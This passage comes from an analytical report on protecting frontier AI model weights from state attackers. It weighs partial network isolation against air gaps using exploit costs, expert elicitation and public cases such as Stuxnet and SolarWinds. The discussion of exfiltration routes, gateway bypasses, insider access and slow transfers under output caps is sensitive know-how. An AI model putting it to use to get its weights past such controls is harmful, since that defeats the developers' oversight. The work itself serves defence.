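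These chances translate directly into the share of the air gap's protection that the gateway keeps if the network is the only route, every attacker at OC3 or above can afford to attack the connected design, and anyone who can afford a route succeeds. Under these assumptions, the gateway keeps 95% of the protection against OC3, 24% against OC4 and almost none against OC5. The third assumption is generous to the attacker, because an operation can have enough money and still fail.

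### When the attacker already owns the tools

RAND objects to this kind of estimate when the attacker is a state. States routinely build and maintain tools such as Chrome exploits and use them many times, so an attack that needs an exploit costing $500,000 to buy or develop can cost a state much less than that. If the state uses the exploit in 20 operations, its cost averages $25,000 per operation. The people planning the next operation care about its marginal cost, the extra money they have to spend given everything they already own. Once the state has paid for the exploit, using it again may cost almost nothing.

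A footnote in Schechter's early paper has the same weakness. He suggests that a system costing $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100, but only if the attacker cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

A leaked price list for the Pegasus phone spyware shows that the cost per phone can fall steeply for a repeat user. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices*, the Israeli company NSO charged $500,000 for installation in 2016 and $650,000 to monitor ten iPhones or Android phones, a total of $115,000 per phone. Another 100 phones cost $800,000, or $8,000 each.

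In the running example, if an OC4 attacker can use the $5 million gateway bypass against 20 targets, the cost per operation is $250,000, or 2.5% of the budget instead of half. The saving depends on how many other organisations use the same gateway. A bypass for a custom-built device works against only one target, so the attacker pays the full cost for the first operation. However, more researchers have looked for flaws in common products, so a custom device may contain mistakes that they would have found.

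Ablon and Bogart's data suggest that stored exploits keep their value well. The average exploit survived 6.9 years before the vulnerability became public, though a quarter lasted less than 1.5 years. Other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile within a year. At a price of $500,000, an exploit that lasts 6.9 years costs about $72,000 a year. Exploits the group studied had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, which would raise the annual cost to about $357,000. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset is small and may not be typical. The data also end in 2016.

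### The cost of being discovered

There is a reply to RAND's objection. Using an exploit risks revealing it, and once the vendor repairs the flaw, the attacker loses the tool. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, put this into a formula for a thief who robs one victim after another:

value of exploit = (expected loot per theft − expected punishment per theft) / chance that a use exposes the exploit

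If each theft brings in $100,000 after allowing for failure and punishment, and each use has a 5% chance of exposing the exploit, the exploit is worth $2 million to the thief. If the chance of exposure doubles to 10%, its value falls by half, to $1 million. The model assumes an unlimited supply of equally attractive victims, which fits credit card thieves better than states trying to steal frontier weights, but the reasoning about exposure applies to both.

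For a state, the corresponding cost of one operation is the chance of exposure times the cost of replacing the tool. With a 5% chance of exposure, the $500,000 exploit lasts 20 operations on average and costs 5% × $500,000 = $25,000 per operation, the same figure as before. If the developer's monitoring raises the chance of exposure to 50%, the cost rises to $250,000. For the $5 million gateway bypass, the same change raises the cost per operation from $250,000 to $2.5 million, a quarter of OC4's budget.

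The $25,000 figure is therefore valid only for targets that are poor at noticing how an attacker got in. A well-monitored gateway can make a tool expensive to use even if the attacker already owns it. Exposing the tool may also cost the attacker more than replacing it, because other operations that depend on it could fail.

This reply is weaker at OC5. A state with several spare exploits for the same gateway can lose one and still use the others, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that a few backups may be enough. A government that gives the theft top priority may accept the loss of even a unique tool. The analyst should therefore do the calculation twice, once with the full cost and once with the marginal cost plus exposure, and check whether the attacker can afford the route in each case.

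### Advantages that have no price

A state can get some of its most useful resources without buying them, so a price of $500,000 per exploit is a poor guide to what it pays. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on model weights, describes how a state can use legal powers instead. Chinese regulations require researchers and organisations with any presence in the country to report the vulnerabilities they find to the government, which according to Nevo passes them to its offensive hacking units. A capable attacker can also break into the channels through which researchers report flaws to vendors and collect new zero-days as they arrive, without paying for them.

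Legal powers matter even more when the developer is based in the attacking state. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against targets on their own soil. An agency that can order a company to give it access doesn't need to bypass the gateway, so the estimated cost of a bypass doesn't apply to it.

Insider access is hard to price because people differ so much, so Nevo argues from probabilities instead. Suppose that 50 employees can read the weights and that the developer is 98% sure of each one. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one would leak. With five such employees, the chance of a leak is about 10%. The calculation treats employees' decisions as independent, but a shared grievance or a single recruiting campaign could affect many of them at once.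 It still shows why the average bribe is the wrong measure of the attack's cost, since an attacker needs only the most willing person, who may act out of ideology or under blackmail and ask for no money.

In the gateway design, an attacker who already has a way in can send the full terabyte under the cap in 93 days, without buying anything to defeat it. The estimated cost would be almost the same whether the transfer took a week or three months, so the analyst has to count delay separately, as time and as a chance of detection.

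### How AI changes the price

In its forecast for 2026, Google expected attackers to use AI to do reconnaissance, find vulnerabilities and develop exploits faster. It expected defenders to benefit from AI too. The forecast includes no cost estimates.

AISI's tests on simulated networks allow a rough estimate of what part of the attack costs. The models used up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At the price RAND quoted in 2024, half a cent per thousand tokens, an attempt costs at most $500, so a model that succeeds three times in ten costs about $1,700 per success. A newer model may cost ten times as much per token, but even $17,000 is a tiny fraction of OC3's budget. The estimate covers only the easier part of a route, because the networks had no defenders and the model started inside them. It also assumes that the attacker can get access to the model.

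If most of an exploit's price reflects scarcity, as Ablon and Bogart found, prices will fall only when AI increases the supply, however cheap searching becomes. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair the same flaws, which would shorten the time a stockpiled exploit stays usable. A $500,000 exploit that lasted one year instead of 6.9 would cost $500,000 a year to own instead of $72,000. AI could therefore make a stockpile more expensive to maintain even if it makes exploits cheaper to find, and a state that relies on its stockpile might lose some of its advantage.

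Exploit prices were already changing quickly before AI could do much of this work. Zerodium's top offer for an iPhone exploit rose from a standard $500,000 in November 2015 to $1.5 million in September 2016, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices*. Red Hot Cyber attributes more recent rises partly to demand and partly to devices being harder to hack.

Suppose the cost of passing the gateway halved every 4.2 months, the doubling time that AISI cites for the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. Task length is not cost, so this is only an illustration. The $5 million barrier would come within OC3's budget after just under ten months and would cost about $690,000 to pass by the end of the year. With the same uncertainty around the estimate as before, the share of the air gap's protection that the gateway keeps against OC3 would drop from 95% to about 35%. An analyst who prices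 the attack only at the start of the year would miss that drop, so the estimate should be dated, include a projected cost for the end of the period, and be updated when a new generation of models appears.

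## Asking experts for probabilities

An analyst cannot learn much about a top state programme from prices or commercial red teams, and so has to ask people who have worked in such programmes or defended against them. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probabilities from specialists when measurements are missing. For model weights, the obvious starting point is the scores RAND published in 2024, which cover all 38 attack vectors and all five tiers of attacker.

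### How RAND produced its scores

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, according to their methods chapter (their conclusion gives 31, but the breakdown adds up to 32). Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six came from national security agencies and six from the information security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations and two insider threat specialists. The people most likely to have seen an OC5 operation from the inside were therefore a small minority.

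The experts estimated how feasible each attack was for each tier. The researchers then showed them tentative scores, asked for corrections over several rounds, and held workshops where the experts could argue. The final scores are what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than true averages, because some people gave ranges or comments instead of numbers.

A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. Each score applies to one operation against one target.

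Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Readers therefore can't tell how many experts supported a given score, or whether those who didn't comment agreed with it or knew too little to object. Showing people a tentative score also tends to draw their answers towards it, so some of the agreement may come from the procedure.

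The researchers threw out claims that known cases disproved, such as a claim that a tier could not carry out an attack its members had already carried out. This is sensible, but it can only raise scores, because public evidence can disprove a claim that an attack is infeasible but not a claim that it is easy. On the other hand, Nevo and colleagues think current assessments may well underestimate the threat, since many state operations never become public. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

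The lowest band, a score of 1, needs particular care because it includes probabilities of up to 20%. If an attack has a 15% chance of success, ten independent operations have an 80% chance of at least one success. Yet RAND treats a score of 1 as "likely infeasible" and generally requires a defence only from the level at which the matching attacker scores above 1.

### The closest comparison in the table

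None of the 38 rows describes a rate-limited gateway or any other kind of partial isolation. The closest available comparison is between "digital access to air-gapped networks" and "finding and exploiting individual zero-days", a common way to attack a system through an existing connection.

| Tier | Individual zero-days | Access to air-gapped networks | Ratio of the two chances |
|---|---|---|---|
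| OC1 | 1 (up to 20%) | 1 (up to 20%) | Could be anything |
| OC2 | 2 (20–40%) | 1 (up to 20%) | At least 1 |
| OC3 | 4 (60–80%) | 2 (20–40%) | 1.5 to 4 |
| OC4 | 5 (over 80%) | 2 (20–40%) | 2 to 5 |
| OC5 | 5 (over 80%) | 4 (60–80%) | 1 to 1.67 |

The ratio could be anywhere from 2 (80/40) to 5 (100/20) for OC4, and from 1 (80/80) to about 1.7 (100/60) for OC5. If we take these figures at face value, an air gap is a serious obstacle to a standard state operation (OC4) but a modest one to a top-priority operation (OC5).

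This is weak evidence about the gateway, mainly because of the victim the experts had in mind. Nevo and colleagues told them to imagine an average technology company with SL1 security, and to add a specific defence only where the attack is aimed at that defence. The air-gap row was therefore scored against an air gap and the zero-day row against an ordinary company, so the ratio compares the air-gapped design with the connected one. Since the designs are nested, this step should be no easier through the gateway than through the ordinary connection, so the ratio is at best a ceiling on the gateway's disadvantage. It doesn't provide the probability for the gateway, the middle design, which is needed to calculate a retained share.

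Each score also covers only a single step, and a lot of work may remain before the theft is complete. Suppose an OC4 team has a 90% chance of succeeding with a zero-day but then needs four more steps, each with an 80% chance. Its overall chance is 37%. If the same team has a 30% chance of crossing an air gap and then needs only two such steps, its overall chance is 19%. The team is therefore 3 times as likely to succeed at the first step with the zero-day, but only 1.9 times as likely to complete the theft.

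The air-gap score is the less certain of the two scores in the ratio. The experts' opinions varied little on software attacks but widely on unusual access to networks, the category that contains the air-gap row. They also varied more for OC4 and OC5 than for weaker attackers. The ratio would be 1.3 to 2.5 if the experts had settled on 3 instead of 2 for OC4's access to air-gapped networks, and at least 4 if they had settled on 1.

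An attacker can also use an attack that neither row covers. RAND gives OC4 a more than 80% chance, a score of 5, with attacks through suppliers of equipment and services or through a less secure second copy of the data. An air gap leaves both of these open, as the earlier sorting of the vectors showed. An OC4 attacker who picks the highest-scoring attack therefore scores 5 against either design, and the ratio falls to between 0.8 and 1.25.

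In the table, six scores rise by two points between OC4 and OC5, and none rises by more. The six are digital access to air-gapped networks, evading physical access controls, armed break-ins, placing a spy among job candidates, putting pressure on the organisation, and gaining access that the organisation itself approves. None of these is an ordinary network attack, which suggests that much of OC5's advantage over OC4 lies in methods that work against both a gateway and an air gap.

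A low score doesn't always mean the attacker lacks the ability, because the experts also had to account for willingness. Military takeover scores only 2 for OC5, probably more because the consequences deter such attackers than because they lack soldiers. The scores also describe 2024, and AISI's tests showed that AI systems have since become much better at attacking networks, so the figures for weaker tiers are probably out of date.

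### Comparing the SL4 and SL5 benchmarks

For each security level, Nevo and colleagues list the measures they estimate a system would need at a minimum. The difference between SL4 and SL5 is not necessarily the value of full isolation, even though the SL4 list includes a form of partial isolation and the SL5 list includes something close to an air gap.

| Area | SL4 benchmark | SL5 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
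| Network | Isolated weight storage with hardware limits on output | Completely isolated network |
| Leaked signals | Protection against eavesdropping and the simplest leaks | Advanced measures such as added noise and time delays |
| Physical access | More guards, and a log of all access | Supervision for everyone, with rigorous device inspections |
| Software suppliers | Only approved applications may run | Only internal or extremely reliable suppliers |
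| Independent security layers | Four | Eight |

But each level is defined against a different attacker, OC4 for SL4 and OC5 for SL5. To measure how much protection SL5 adds, an analyst would need the same attacker's chance of defeating each benchmark, which RAND does not estimate.

Even with those two numbers, the analyst couldn't attribute the difference to isolation. SL5 adds 17 measures to those of SL4, and only three of them directly restrict network connections. The extra layers alone could account for a large difference. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past each layer and the layers are independent, the chance of getting past four is 6.25% and past eight is 0.4%, a 16-fold reduction in risk without any change to the network. For an attacker with a 90% chance at each layer, the figures are 66% and 43%.

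RAND also qualifies "completely isolated" with "except for production use", which exempts the copies of the weights that serve users. It says developers need more research before they can run production models at SL5. A developer with a public service would therefore still have copies outside the isolated network, and stealing one of them would be enough to obtain the weights.

The top two of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' five levels for research ideas also combine isolated facilities with other measures, namely intensive vetting and divided supply chains. A cleaner comparison would ask the experts about two versions of SL5, one with every measure in place and one that replaces only the isolated network with SL4's limited output.

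### What the experts disagreed about

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and differed on SL3 mostly in the details. They disagreed about the basics of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

Both of these views make the choice between a gateway and an air gap unimportant, but for opposite reasons. Suppose one expert puts OC5's chances of success against the connected, gateway and air-gapped designs at 4%, 3% and 2%, while another puts them at 99%, 98% and 97%. The averages are 51.5%, 50.5% and 49.5%, which give the weights about an even chance of surviving the year. Neither expert believes that. The retained share is 50% for each expert and for the average, but in every case the air gap lowers OC5's chances by only two percentage points compared with the connected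 design. The risk ratio between the gateway and the air gap is 1.5 for the first expert and 1.01 for the second.

When experts split into opposing groups, an analyst should report each group's estimates separately instead of publishing only a midpoint. RAND describes the range of opinion in words but gives a single score for each attack and tier, so readers can't tell what each group estimated.

The experts agreed more on which measures belong in each benchmark than on which provide the most protection. This makes a retained share hard to estimate, because it depends on how much one measure contributes. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would most harm productivity, collaboration and culture, and output limits were among the disputed measures. Experts also disagreed about whether a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens.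 That number affects the comparison, because each additional person adds to the risk common to both the gateway and the air gap.

### What the 2026 standard adds

The SL5 Task Force has since turned some of these ideas into draft requirements. It is a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and its technical work involves about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI laboratories and government specialists. In version 0.1 of the standard, Thiergart and colleagues prohibit every connection between a developer's SL5 network and external networks.

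The developer may still link its own sites. Traffic between them has to pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that one manufacturer's mistake doesn't expose the data. Each Weight Enclave has to stay within a single facility, and no network may join two enclaves directly. If a transfer between enclaves exceeds the cap on outgoing data, staff have to carry it on encrypted media.

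In this design, partial isolation sits inside a more isolated network, so an outside attacker has to cross two boundaries. If an attacker has a 30% chance of entering the wider network and then a 40% chance of getting the weights through the enclave's boundary, the overall chance is 12%. If the enclave's boundary faced the internet directly, the chance would be 40%. So an analyst can't apply an estimate for the gateway in the running example to a Weight Enclave, even if both have the same cap.

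Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether long-distance links can withstand state attackers, even with several encryption devices in series. If they can't, developers may be unable to train one model across several sites. One speculative alternative in the draft standard is to carry training updates between sites once a day on physical media. Thiergart and colleagues also haven't set a number for the cap, which they expect to depend on the model's size and the threat.

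The standard's requirements reflect what many specialists think a developer should build, but it contains no probabilities of theft. An analyst who wants to know how much each requirement reduces the risk still has to ask specialists.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke's classical model is a stricter way to combine expert opinions. Each expert answers the questions of interest and also test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Experts who do well on the test questions get more weight in the final estimate.

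For each unknown quantity, the expert usually gives three values: one that the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and one that the truth has only a 5% chance of exceeding. These create four intervals, and over many questions the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, lists two measures of performance, statistical accuracy and information. Statistical accuracy is a measure of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen:

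statistical accuracy = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ s ln(s/p))

N is the number of test questions, p is the expected share of answers in each interval, s is the share that actually fell there, and χ² is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. The result is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss the expected pattern by at least this much by chance. Information is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The expert's weight is statistical accuracy multiplied by information, and the analyst can set the weight to zero if statistical accuracy falls below a chosen limit.

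Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. For Expert A, the numbers of true answers in the four intervals are 1, 4, 4 and 1, which gives a statistical accuracy of 0.83. For Expert B, they are 3, 2, 2 and 3. Six true answers fall outside B's ranges, which should contain nine out of ten, so B's statistical accuracy is only 0.002. Even if B's ranges were narrow enough to earn twice A's information score, B would get less than 1% of the combined weight.

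This severity is useful if the test is fair, but ten questions are a small sample, and the calculation treats them as independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for dependent test questions. Under a simpler rule for correlated data, ten answers with an average correlation of 0.2 carry about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 3.6, independent ones. Using 3.6 instead of ten raises Expert B's statistical accuracy from 0.002 to about 0.15, which is no longer strong evidence of poor calibration. Answers to security questions can easily be correlated, for example if several questions concern the same year's ransomware attacks.

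Researchers can check the weights by cross-validation, which means calculating them from some of the test questions and testing the weighted estimates on the rest. Success would show that performance carries over to similar questions, but not that it carries over to secret state operations.

### How researchers have used experts on cyberattacks

The closest precedent is a study of attacks that exploit a software flaw to run the attacker's code on another machine. In *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks*, Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012) asked experts about 24 scenarios and combined the answers with Cooke's method. Expected success rates ranged from 15% to 67% in the 16 scenarios involving servers, and from 43% to 67% in the eight involving clients, such as users' own computers.

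The server results are more relevant to a gateway that reads outside requests. The attacker is about 4.5 times as likely to succeed in the worst server scenario as in the best one, so a single label such as "server with a network connection" covers very different risks. Like RAND's scores, the rates apply to only one step. They don't include what the attacker does after running the code. But the design is a good model for a study of isolation because it uses scenarios to identify the effects of different protective measures, whereas RAND's benchmarks change many measures at once.

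Sommestad and colleagues consulted experts because there were no quantitative data on how difficult such attacks were or how well defences worked. In *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues explain that experiments would be expensive because they would require many security experts and many scenarios. They collected judgements from 15 experts alongside an international cyber defence exercise.

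In *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2012) also used a cyber defence exercise and considered both observations and expert assessments. They studied three variables: the attacker's access, a memory protection that stops some malicious code from running, and the severity of the flaws the attacker could exploit. The exercise fixed the other relevant conditions. A developer could similarly ask experts to predict the results of red-team tests against its gateway before the tests begin.

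How an attack is divided into questions also matters. *Modelling Cyber-Security Experts' Decision Making Processes using Aggregation Operators* (2016) reports an exercise with 39 experts chosen by GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. They answered one set of questions about components an attacker had to compromise and another about components an attacker only had to bypass. The same distinction applies to a gateway, because an attacker may need to take it over or may be able to hide stolen data in the replies it is supposed to pass.

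Wording can make a numerical answer ambiguous. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) considers how much a language model would help a criminal group develop and deploy malware. It sets the baseline chance of success without a model at 25% and suggests that the models of the time might add "5-10%". The new chance is 30–35% if that means percentage points, but about 26–28% if it means a proportion of the baseline. It is safer to ask experts for the probabilities both with and without the model. The study also publishes every expert's anonymised estimates, so readers can see disagreement that a mean would hide.

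### Questions to ask about partial isolation

Before answering, every expert should read the same description of the running example, including whether "the attacker" means a single operation or everything a tier might attempt in a year. The questions below assume one OC4 operation per year.

- Out of 100 such operations against the air-gapped design, how many would obtain a complete, usable copy of the weights?
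- Consider only operations that would fail against the air-gapped design. If the developer added the gateway and changed nothing else, how many out of 100 would succeed?
- Consider only operations that would fail against the gateway design. If an ordinary connection replaced the gateway, how many out of 100 would succeed?
- In the cases where adding the gateway lets the attacker succeed, would the attacker usually take over the gateway or send stolen data through it in a permitted form?
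- How long would the transfer take, and what is the chance that staff would detect it on a given day?
- Would an air gap make staff carry more drives than they would with a gateway, and how would that change the first answer?

Call the first three answers a, g and c, written as probabilities. The risks follow from them:

p_airgap = a

p_partial = a + (1 − a) × g

p_connected = p_partial + (1 − p_partial) × c

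If an expert answers 30%, 20% and 75%, the residual risk is 30% for the air gap, 44% for the gateway and 86% for the connected design. The gateway keeps (86 − 44) / (86 − 30), or 75%, of the air gap's protection, and the risk ratio is 44 / 30, or 1.47.

Asking in this way keeps the three risks in the right order. It also has a less obvious benefit, which is that a cancels out of the retained share:

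retained share = c(1 − g) / (1 − (1 − g)(1 − c))

Another expert might put the air gap's risk at 60% but give the same answers for g and c. The three risks would then be 60%, 68% and 92%, but the retained share would still be 75%. Experts who disagree about how often an air gap fails can therefore agree on how much of its protection a gateway keeps. This is useful because RAND's experts disagreed so much about the ways around an air gap. The risk ratio, however, depends on a, and falls to 1.13 for this second expert.

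The share still means little where isolation hardly helps. With a at 98%, the share is again 75%, but the air gap's full protection is less than two percentage points. The second question is also hard to answer well, because operations that fail against an air gap are not typical. They may have weaker teams or face more alert defenders, so g could be lower than an expert would guess for operations in general. If the air gap leads staff to carry many more drives, the designs are no longer nested, and the expert should estimate the risk under each design directly.

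Experts should give a range as well as a central value for each answer. They should answer privately, explain their reasons to one another, and then revise their answers privately. Keeping both rounds of answers lets the analyst see whether the discussion brought out new information or just moved everyone towards the most confident speaker.

### Whether anyone can be calibrated on OC5

Cooke's method needs test questions that resemble the real ones. For weaker attackers, an analyst can ask experts to predict the results of red-team tests, defence exercises or AI attacks on simulated networks. The outcomes arrive within weeks, and the method soon gives less weight to an expert who is consistently overconfident. OC5 operations don't provide results like these, because the attacker keeps each operation secret and the victim may never know it took place.

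Questions about public facts are a poor test of how well experts can judge covert state operations. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) applies Cooke's method to security experts, and one of its test questions is how many new types of ransomware appeared over the last year. Someone could answer it well from reading industry reports and still know nothing about how a state gets a technician hired at a data centre. The GCHQ exercise had a related problem, since its experts had to judge how often a type of attack was publicly reported and whether a public tool existed for it, which gives little information about techniques that a state has kept secret.

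Famous past operations would make better questions, but the operations that become public may not be representative. Suppose that 60 out of 100 OC5 operations succeed, and that the public learns of 10% of the successes and 50% of the failures. The public record would contain 6 successes and 20 failures, a success rate of 23%. An expert who had learned perfectly from that record would answer 23% when the correct answer was 60%, yet would still score very well on test questions drawn from the same record. If successes were more likely than failures to become public, the expert's estimate would be too high instead.

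There are also very few cases. RAND describes OC5 as the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise. Even if nothing were secret, an analyst would need about 40 comparable operations with known outcomes to distinguish a true success rate of 60% from one of 80% with reasonable reliability.

An intelligence agency could do somewhat better by testing cleared experts on classified operations and releasing the experts' weights without the questions. But the agency would know most about its own operations and about foreign ones that someone had detected, so the test would still omit undetected foreign operations. Outsiders would have to trust both the test and the agency's choice of cases.

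It is more practical to divide an OC5 attack into parts and test experts on the parts they can observe, such as how long a skilled team takes to find a flaw in the gateway, or whether monitoring staff notice a slow transfer. The analyst can then weight the experts' answers on those steps by how well they predicted. There may be no fair way to test their estimates of the chance that a state already has an employee in place, or a secret flaw in the hardware cap, and a good score on the observable steps doesn't justify giving anyone's opinion on that chance extra weight. If one expert puts it at 10% and another at 80%, the final estimate has to include both numbers.

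## Checking the estimate against real breaches, and why comparisons are scarce

Nobody can directly test an expert's estimate of a secret state operation, but an analyst can use publicly known attacks on isolated systems as a limited check. A single confirmed crossing disproves the claim that air gaps always hold, and a collection of crossings shows which routes attackers have used. For each case, the analyst needs to know what crossed the gap, whether data came back out and how long the operation lasted. Whether data came out matters most in the running example, because an attacker whose malware gets in but sends nothing back has not stolen the weights.

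### Malware that crossed air gaps

The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware built to sabotage the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Symantec, a security company, published a long analysis of it in February 2011. The code had to work on computers that were probably not connected to the internet, so the attackers built every instruction for the sabotage into it. Most accounts say that a removable drive carried it in, which is plausible because the code could spread on such drives. But Symantec calls its own account of the entry speculation and says a contractor or an insider may have introduced the code.

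Stuxnet did not need to bring files out, but some data may have left the plant earlier. Symantec reasoned that the attackers needed the plant's design documents and suggested that an insider or an earlier piece of malware had stolen them.

The Stuxnet operation stayed hidden for years. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) describes an early version that someone submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007 and that may have been operating since November 2005. The first public report of Stuxnet came in June 2010, at least two years and seven months after the attackers released that version. According to the paper, other versions exist that nobody has recovered.

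In 2008, a worm called agent.btz spread through classified US military networks. In *Defending a New Domain*, Lynn (2010), then the US deputy defence secretary, wrote that it arrived on a flash drive that someone inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. He blamed a foreign intelligence agency and wrote that the worm had created a beachhead from which data "could be transferred" to foreign servers, but he did not claim that any data had left.

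*Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) reports that analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) found the worm on both the secret and the top-secret network in October 2008, after noticing the signals it sent in search of instructions. Officials said they had no evidence that it ever reached its controller or delivered secret documents. New infections subsided in early 2009, but the clean-up took nearly 14 months, according to *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010). Investigators never identified the first infected drive.

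Nakashima calls such networks air-gapped, but Shachtman reports that both had very thin connections to the public internet, so under the strict definition they were partially isolated. The worm came in on media that someone carried in, which could also have happened with a full air gap. Nothing apparently got out through the thin links, which is mildly encouraging for the gateway design, but an officer who took part told Shachtman that it was unclear how much information the worm had gathered and whether any had escaped.

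The worm was also fairly crude. Symantec had given its family the lowest risk rating, and some of the people who fought it doubted that a spy agency would have sent it. Evidently, getting malware across an air gap does not always take an OC5 operation. Finding something valuable on the other side and bringing it back is harder, and agent.btz is not known to have done so.

### Seventeen frameworks and one persistent group

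The largest collection of cases comes from another security company. ESET (2021) compared all 17 malware frameworks (sets of tools built to pass information secretly between an air-gapped system and an attacker) that were publicly known at the time. The frameworks spanned 15 years, and every one used USB drives to cross the gap.

ESET found no confirmed case of attackers using the leaked signals that researchers have demonstrated in laboratories. This supports leaving such signals out of the estimate for a terabyte of weights, which they are too slow to carry anyway. The finding is weaker evidence for leaving them out of an estimate for encryption keys, because an attack that left no drive behind would be harder to discover.

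About half of the frameworks could only send information out, so the attacker had to decide in advance which files the tool should look for and could not change its instructions later. Attackers ran most of the frameworks remotely, by infecting an internet-connected computer and waiting for someone to carry a drive from it to the isolated network. A smaller group seems to have relied on a person at the site who handled the drives.

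ESET describes what the tools were designed to do, which is not always what they achieved. Its researchers could not determine how the operators of Ramsay, one of the 17, got data out of isolated machines, according to Schneier on Security. Three others appear only in leaked documents, and ESET had no samples to examine. Several frameworks were active for many years before anyone exposed them, although some of the dates are inferred.

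All 17 tools attacked Windows, and more than three quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on Windows automatically running programs from a drive. Servers that run large AI models mostly use Linux, so an attacker could not simply reuse these tools against them, but this is a modest obstacle for a state with its own developers.

In 2024, ESET described two campaigns by the espionage group GoldenJackal. The group attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019, and ESET detected its tools there again in July 2021. From May 2022 to March 2024, the group repeatedly used a new set of tools against a government organisation in an EU country.

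In ESET's reconstruction of the embassy attack, a drive had to cross the gap at least four times. It carried the first malware in and a description of the isolated computer out, then further tools in and stolen files out. If staff took a drive in and back out once a week, an attacker could finish this in about two weeks. The delay from carrying data by hand would therefore offer little protection over a year.

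ESET found the program that collected stolen files from drives on the internet-connected side, but not the program that must have copied them off the isolated computer. The theft itself is therefore an inference, though a strong one.

Attackers can also start from a neighbouring organisation. Trend Micro observed the group Tropic Trooper moving from a military hospital to the military's physically isolated network. A developer that guards its own offices well could be exposed this way through a contractor or equipment supplier.

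The malware in these cases mostly looked for documents, and none of the reports describes the theft of a single file as large as a terabyte. The clearest bulk loss involved no malware. Nakashima notes that the defences introduced after agent.btz did not stop someone from passing massive amounts of information from a classified network to WikiLeaks. The government charged an army intelligence analyst over the leak.

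For the running example, the cases show that the chance of theft across an air gap is not negligible, at least against attackers with state backing. They show much less about the risk the gateway adds, which depends on attacks through the gateway itself, because none of these operations tested a gateway. Carried media and corrupt employees exist in both isolated designs, so evidence about them raises both p_partial and p_airgap.

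### SolarWinds and the classified networks

The SolarWinds campaign comes closer to a comparison, because it affected a government that runs both connected and isolated networks. In 2020, attackers whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds's network management program. The company estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed an affected update. The campaign ran for about nine months before the security firm FireEye exposed it in December. In February 2021, the White House official Anne Neuberger said the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

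Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that the attackers had got into some of his department's unclassified systems but that he had seen no break-in to the classified ones. The Department of Justice said that the attackers might have read email in about 3% of its accounts, and that it had no indication of any effect on classified systems.

Isolation probably did help, because the malicious code needed to contact its operators over the internet and a separate network would have cut that connection. But the unclassified and classified networks may not be a fair comparison between a connected design and an air gap, even with the same attacker in the same year.

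Officials can only report the break-ins they have found. Before 2008, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated," Lynn later said, according to Defence IQ. The classified networks may also have used different software or installed updates later, in which case their suppliers and procedures protected them as much as their isolation did. The attackers may not have tried to reach them, since the unclassified email was valuable and much easier to get. Even a perfect comparison of classified and unclassified networks would leave out partially isolated ones, so an analyst could not use it to calculate what share of the protection partial isolation retains.

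The figure of 18,000 does not provide a success rate either. The attackers went on to exploit about 109 of those organisations, or 0.6%, but they chose which victims to pursue, and nobody outside the operation knows how many others they tried and failed to exploit further.

### Configuration errors

A network can also be less isolated than the people who rely on it believe. Nakashima called the military's classified networks air-gapped despite their limited links to the internet, and one wrong gateway rule can let through traffic that the designers meant to block.

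An estimate for the gateway should therefore include the chance that someone has set it up wrongly. If e is that chance, the risk becomes:

p_partial = (1 − e) × risk with a working gateway + e × risk with a misconfigured one

In the earlier example of an expert's answers, the risks were 30% for the air gap, 44% for the gateway and 86% for the connected design. If there is a 10% chance that a mistake makes the gateway no better than an ordinary connection, its risk rises to 0.9 × 44% + 0.1 × 86%, or about 48%, and the share of the air gap's protection that it keeps falls from 75% to about 68%. Staff can also make mistakes with an air gap, such as leaving a maintenance cable connected, so the analyst should apply the same kind of correction there. It will probably be smaller, because checking for a stray cable is easier than checking every rule in a gateway.

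### Secrecy and undetected thefts

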